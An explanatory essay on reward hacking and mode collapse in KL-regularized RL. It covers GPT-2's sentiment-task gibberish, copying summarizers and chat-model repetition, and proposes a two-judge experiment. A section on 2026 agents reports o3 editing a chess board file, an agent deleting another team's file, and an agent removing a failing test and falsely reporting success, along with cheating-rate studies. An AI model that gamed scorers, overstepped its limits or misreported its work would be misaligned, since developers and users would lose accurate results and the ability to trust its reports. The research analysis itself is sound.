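Even when the reward makes no errors, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective can produce very little variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the odds between two texts. If the texts are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one $e^{100}$, or about 10^43, times as likely. If their rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as under the reference model at any β, so a rare good answer remains rare relative to an equally good common one.

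This seems to contradict *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse in the sense that the optimal policy gives every text some probability as long as the reference model does. But in the three-continuation example, the neutral text keeps a probability of only 0.007% at β = 0.5, and few people would call the result varied. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires all high-reward texts to have a high probability.

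The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* overstates the paper's argument, because the result depends on β. The claim in the conference abstract is only that common settings tend to produce a concentrated target distribution. A β of 0.001 is common in training on mathematics and code, which is 200 times smaller than the tutorial's starting value of 0.2. At 0.2, a difference of 0.1 in reward changes the odds between two reviews by a factor of only 1.6, but a difference of 2 changes them by a factor of 22,000, so emphatic praise still largely replaces mild approval.

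GX-Chen and colleagues fix the target by changing the reward. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and raises the rewards of rare good answers by just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both answers equally. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up with a single answer, while many runs with MARA gave both about equally often.

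In a test on open-ended chat requests, ordinary training did much less harm. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 before training to 3.88 or 3.96 afterwards, a drop smaller than the margin of error, and the wording became more varied. MARA reached 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of penalty.

On the sentiment task, MARA would be risky with an unreliable classifier, because it treats any gibberish that scores above the threshold as a good answer and compensates for its low probability. In the three-continuation example with a threshold of 2 and β at 1, gibberish and the positive text would each get 47%, even if the reference model gave gibberish a probability of $e^{-100}$. In practice, MARA adjusts only texts that the policy has already sampled, which would protect it from strings that rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*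 (2026) proposes instead dividing each reward by the text's current probability, so that the policy writes texts in proportion to their rewards. Without a penalty, this method would give gibberish 76% in the example. Both methods restore variety among high-scoring texts and assume that the scores are reliable.

### What a finite run reaches

All these results describe the optimal policy, but a PPO run may stop far from it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For example, when the gibberish has a probability of $e^{-100}$ under the reference model and β is 0.05, the optimal policy writes almost nothing but gibberish, yet a policy that always writes the positive continuation falls only about 0.55 short. Training would not reveal this shortfall, because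 even two million samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include the gibberish.

Training has to reach such strings in small steps. If a continuation with one "easily" scores well, the policy writes the word more often, so continuations with two become common enough to sample and reward, and so on. The KL penalty can prevent this even when the final string's extra reward would outweigh its penalty, because the same must be true of every intermediate text.

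In an idealized model, stopping training early has the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose that training without a penalty changes the log odds between two texts at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. After a time $t$, the policy is the reference model multiplied by $e^{tr}$ and rescaled, which is exactly the optimum for a KL coefficient of $1/t$. In the stock-praise example, clichés take over at a time of about 2.6, and gibberish takes over only after about 17 times as long. This may be why the short unpenalized movie-review runs of Ramamurthy and colleagues produced stock praise instead of gibberish. Real PPO runs follow this idealized model only loosely, and the two experiments also used different classifiers and prompts.

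*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping a run without one at the same divergence. It cites a finding that, at a given divergence, the penalty raises the measured reward but not the true reward. This is compatible with the penalty's large effect in the movie-review experiments, where the runs with and without a penalty ended at different divergences.

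A finite run can also lose more variety than the optimal policy would. When the answers 1 and 2 earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. Runs that settled on a single answer therefore lost too much variety, unless the reference model almost never wrote one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already preferred, but apparently not all did, and the formula can't explain a run that settled on 2.

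Researchers disagree about what causes this extra loss. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the reverse KL divergence that reinforcement learning minimizes, because it lets a policy miss some likely outputs of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds a term that approximates the forward KL divergence within each group of sampled answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of the divergence matters mainly when a model is too limited to match its target, and that a flexible model can match a varied target either way. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, suspect the update rule, which can keep reinforcing an action the policy already takes. They propose a version in which a fixed reward changes the policy by a fixed amount. It avoided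 collapse in their tests, but they could not tell where it would converge beyond the simplest settings.

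## What do these failures teach about reward hacking in general?

The sentiment task shows how training can exploit a flawed score, a lesson that applies well beyond GPT-2. It is a much weaker guide to AI agents that cheat on their tasks, because those agents have tools, follow instructions and can leave work that looks finished but isn't. The gibberish that the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive also counts as reward hacking only if someone judges it by a standard other than the classifier.

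### Why the lesson might carry over

In the 2019 run without a penalty, PPO searched for text that scored well on a fixed classifier that made mistakes. The same can happen outside sentiment tasks, whenever a program trains against a fixed score that is only roughly right, whether the score comes from a classifier, software tests or a network trained on human choices. Branwen's music model, for instance, could get high scores for repetitive tunes from a reward model trained on a person's ratings.

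A policy can exploit a score without intending to or understanding how the score works. GPT-2 never receives a description of the classifier, but it can still learn to exploit it through many attempts and an update rule that favors the high-scoring ones.

Selecting texts by score favors those whose scores are too high, even when the errors are random. Suppose that a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If someone draws 100 texts and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 3.5 points above the mean on average. Half of that gain is quality and half is error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but the text is still better than average. Quality falls while the score rises only if the largest errors occur on bad texts, as they did with the gibberish.

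Ramamurthy and colleagues' unpenalized movie-review policies were a milder case. Human raters found their reviews more positive but less coherent. The reward measured sentiment fairly well but did not measure coherence, which readers also cared about.

### Why it might not

In this task, GPT-2 can only choose the next token, a few dozen times at most. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The equivalent in the sentiment task would be for GPT-2 to overwrite its recorded scores, which it has no means of doing.

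The hacks also arise differently. GPT-2 samples a high-scoring word by chance, and PPO reinforces it over many updates. A chess agent can find an exploit within a single game, without any change to its weights, although earlier training may have made it more likely to look for one.

A skeptic could also classify the gibberish as an adversarial example, an input, usually found by deliberate search, that makes a model err badly. Gupta and colleagues got confident predictions on meaningless sentences without any reinforcement learning. On this view, the 2019 result mainly shows that text classifiers rely on keywords, and PPO was one of several ways to find that out. The objection is weaker for the wedding parties. A wedding is a happy event, so the reward model didn't necessarily make a gross error. The reward had no term for variety or for staying with the original story.

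Anyone who reads "easily easily easily" can see that something has gone wrong. A student who learns about reward hacking from this example gets no practice spotting hacks that look like good work.

### What makes the gibberish a hack?

The 2019 mock task defined its true goal as the classifier's score, so a policy that averages +8.0 with gibberish is more successful than one that writes readable praise but scores lower. To call the result a hack, a reader has to apply a standard from outside the experiment, such as whether a person would accept the text as a happy continuation of the story.

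Showing a hack therefore requires measuring the reward that training raises and separately checking whether that reward still tracks what people wanted. The same text can be a hack in one experiment but not in another. If the policy trains on a reward model learned from the classifier's choices, the classifier's score can serve as the second measurement. Gibberish then counts as a hack in that experiment only if it scores high with the reward model and low with the classifier. The 2019 experiment showed little sign of this kind of hacking at a divergence of 8 nats, since policies trained on enough simulated choices nearly matched those trained directly on the classifier.

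The KL penalty complicates the definition of reward hacking, because Ziegler and colleagues counted it as part of the goal in the style tasks. On that view, the run without a penalty optimized only half of the goal, and the other half, coherence and topic, predictably suffered.

People are the obvious choice for a second judge. In 2019 they often disagreed with the classifier, preferring the human-trained policy on 77% of excerpts. But human judgments are expensive and slow to collect, so researchers often use another classifier, which makes its own errors. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, measured how much the choice of classifier matters. They tested nine systems that steer text toward a requested sentiment, seven of them built on GPT-2. Each system wrote one positive and one negative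 text for each of 7,231 prompts, and they repeated the whole test with different random seeds, for three runs in total. Three classifiers then checked whether each text's sentiment matched the request. The table shows the percentage of matches for the three systems with the highest averages.

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average of the three | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
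| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 97.4 |

DistilBERT and T5 put GeDi first, while DeBERTa puts it well behind the other two. The winner also depends on how the three classifiers are combined, since Prior CTG has the best average and GeDi wins the majority vote. The disagreement is mostly about the top places. Rankings by average and by majority vote have a correlation of 0.98, and all three classifiers give a system called DExperts about 50%, the score a system would get if it ignored the request.

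Part of the reason is that DeBERTa rarely labels a text positive. On labeled Yelp reviews, 98% of its positive labels were correct, but it identified only 73% of the positive reviews. Almost all of GeDi's negative texts passed, so its 81% with DeBERTa implies that only about 62% of its positive texts did. This does not explain why Prior CTG was not affected in the same way. Lorandi and Belz took the DeBERTa classifier from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, so the classifier and the method may reflect similar assumptions about what positive text looks like.

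GeDi steers GPT-2 with a separate model, and its scores still differ by almost 17 points between T5 and DeBERTa. The gap between two classifiers' scores could be much larger for a policy that trains against one of them for thousands of updates. A gap is therefore weak evidence of hacking unless researchers also know how large it was before training.

Fluency measures disagree too. Lorandi and Belz compared perplexity with SLOR, which corrects a text's probability for how common its individual words are. Across all the sentiment systems, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). Without the two large chat models, the correlation was −0.98. That is close to perfect agreement, because fluent text has low perplexity and high SLOR. The remaining systems all build on GPT-2, so the choice of measure probably matters little for the movie-review task.

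### When human judges prefer the shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues, whose paper printed the gibberish, also describe a shortcut that produces readable text. They trained the 774M GPT-2 on 60,000 human choices to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and, separately, news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and the policies became "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source.

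| Result for the policy trained on 60,000 choices | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to a policy that first trained on human-written summaries | 80% | 74% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate, as judged by the researchers | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

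The simplest baseline, the first three sentences of the source, beat the trained policy. This baseline also beat the human-written summaries in 97% of comparisons on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail.

Copying has an advantage, since a sentence taken from the source usually remains true. The policy that first trained on human-written summaries copied far less, and only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which lets them work faster. Another possible reason is that labelers had to mark down information missing from the text. The researchers cut long posts off at 500 tokens, so a human-written summary might mention something from the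 part they removed.

ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one, ranked the policies differently from the labelers. On news, the copying policy averaged 28.7, below the 31.1 of a model trained only on human-written summaries. The policy that combined both kinds of training scored 31.6, yet labelers preferred the copying policy to it. ROUGE can't show which ranking is right without a separate judgment of what makes a good summary, because it rewards similarity to the same human-written summaries that the labelers disliked.

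All these policies were trained with a KL penalty, with β set to 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. The penalty did little to prevent copying because copied sentences are fluent and GPT-2 sometimes copied even before reward training. The researchers found out how much the policies copied by counting copied sentences, which required them to suspect copying first. Copying is a better model than the gibberish for reward hacking in assistants, where an answer can be fluent, please the evaluator and still fall short of what the developers wanted.

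### Did the same training make chat models repetitive?

The LessWrong post that reported the wedding parties was mainly about text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that kept giving the same answers. The post's original title attributed this repetition to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The wedding parties made that explanation plausible because they were an example of what reward training could do to a language model.

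But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects the mistake. Its author recalls discussing the model's odd behavior with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. According to a reply under the correction, OpenAI later described the method, FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use PPO to train the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

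Even with the correction, reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior by imitation.

The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a rough comparison between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts that called for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two tuned models. The comparison gave no reason to think that RLHF reduces variety more than supervised fine-tuning does.

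Four prompts are a small sample, and asking a model to choose a single number is a narrow test, because the model could pass and still end every story with a wedding. An attempt to compare whole texts by turning each into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning failed because similar texts produced lists that were far apart.

Other observations suggest that RLHF does matter. In one experiment, over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. One experienced user found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer away from a single style of verse than text-davinci-002. But these observations don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. That would require comparing models with the same base and data that differ only in training method.

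Repetition can be desirable in a chat model. If the model's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, developers generally want it to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations out of five. The sentiment task shows that reward training can cause collapse, but not what caused the repetition in a particular chat model or whether that repetition was a mistake.

### How agents cheat in 2026

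Companies now measure reward hacking in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, it listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between these rates mean little because the confidence intervals can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

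Faisal lists three kinds of cheating in the test: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. GPT-2's gibberish is also of the second kind, but GPT-2 had no scorer to tamper with and no boundary to cross.

These rates are not comparable to the 2019 result. All six printed continuations from the unpenalized policy were gibberish because training had made gibberish its normal output. Gray Swan measures how often a finished model takes a shortcut across varied tasks, so its rates depend heavily on which tasks it chose.

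What agents read can also lead them to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who then saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In the sentiment task, by contrast, a low score makes the model less likely to produce that text again.

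Instructions can also reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined each of the 1,518 records. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The movie-review GPT-2 only continues text, so a similar warning would serve as the opening of a review, not as an instruction.

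The need for a second judge carries over more directly. Without a warning, the agents in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. The two figures cover different models, and one is a share of passes while the other is a share of all logs, but these differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. NIST warns that its figures count only the cheating its tool detected, not how often models cheat. UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, uses a language model to look for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds.

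*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in the tasks and having a program detect their use. As with the known reward in the sentiment task, researchers control the answer they want to measure. But the program detects only the shortcuts they planted.

In ordinary use, the evidence of a hack may be in a file that nobody opens. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent removed a failing test and then reported, with a check mark, that it had converted the tests. The report was fluent and on topic, so a reader would have to compare it with the code to find the problem.

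Training against a flawed score still matters for agents. Faisal cites research by Anthropic from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. The sentiment task can't show this effect, because a GPT-2 that only continues movie reviews has hardly any other behavior that the cheating could affect.

### A run that would show the hack

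Most published versions of the task lack a proper second judge, but adding one would take little compute. An experiment with one could start from the tutorial's GPT-2 and DistilBERT classifier and use log odds as the reward, because a probability is capped at 1, which would weaken the effect. It should use fixed KL coefficients instead of a controller, such as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. On the log-odds scale, 0.4 is about as strict as the tutorial's starting value. Three seeds for each value make 18 runs.

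The runs should be longer than the tutorial's, which might end before any gibberish appears. With ten times as many continuations, all 18 runs would take about 15 days on the graphics card that Weights & Biases used, and less time on a newer one. Saving the policy at regular intervals would show when the judgments begin to diverge.

A second classifier with a different design and different training data should score the same texts, but it should not be used for training or choosing settings. The T5 model that Lorandi and Belz used is one candidate. Before training starts, both classifiers should be tested on short review fragments that people have labeled. Otherwise, a classifier that rarely labels a text positive, like their DeBERTa, could create a gap between the two classifiers' scores even without hacking.

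Two classifiers may both overrate texts that contain the same keywords, so people also need to read the output. Readers could judge 200 continuations from one seed at each coefficient, mixed with 200 from the reference model and 200 from real reviews, without knowing the source of each text. They should rate coherence and positivity separately. At ten seconds per text, the 1,600 texts would take each reader about four and a half hours. A percentage based on 200 texts has a margin of error of at most 7 points. Afterwards, readers should see many continuations from one policy side by side to spot repetition.

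The table shows how to interpret the results if the training classifier's score rises as β falls.

| Second classifier | Readers, one text at a time | Readers, side by side | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Sensible and positive | Varied | Real improvement |
| Flat or falling | Less sensible or no more positive | Any | Training exploits errors specific to one classifier |
| Rises | Nonsense | Any | The classifiers share an error |
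| Rises | Sensible and positive | The same phrases recur | Collapse that needs no scoring error |

Based on the earlier experiments, recurring phrases should appear at moderate penalty coefficients, and nonsense only in long runs with little or no penalty. A last check is to swap the classifiers' roles and train again. If the original policy was exploiting errors specific to one classifier, the new policy should score high with T5 but lose its advantage with DistilBERT.
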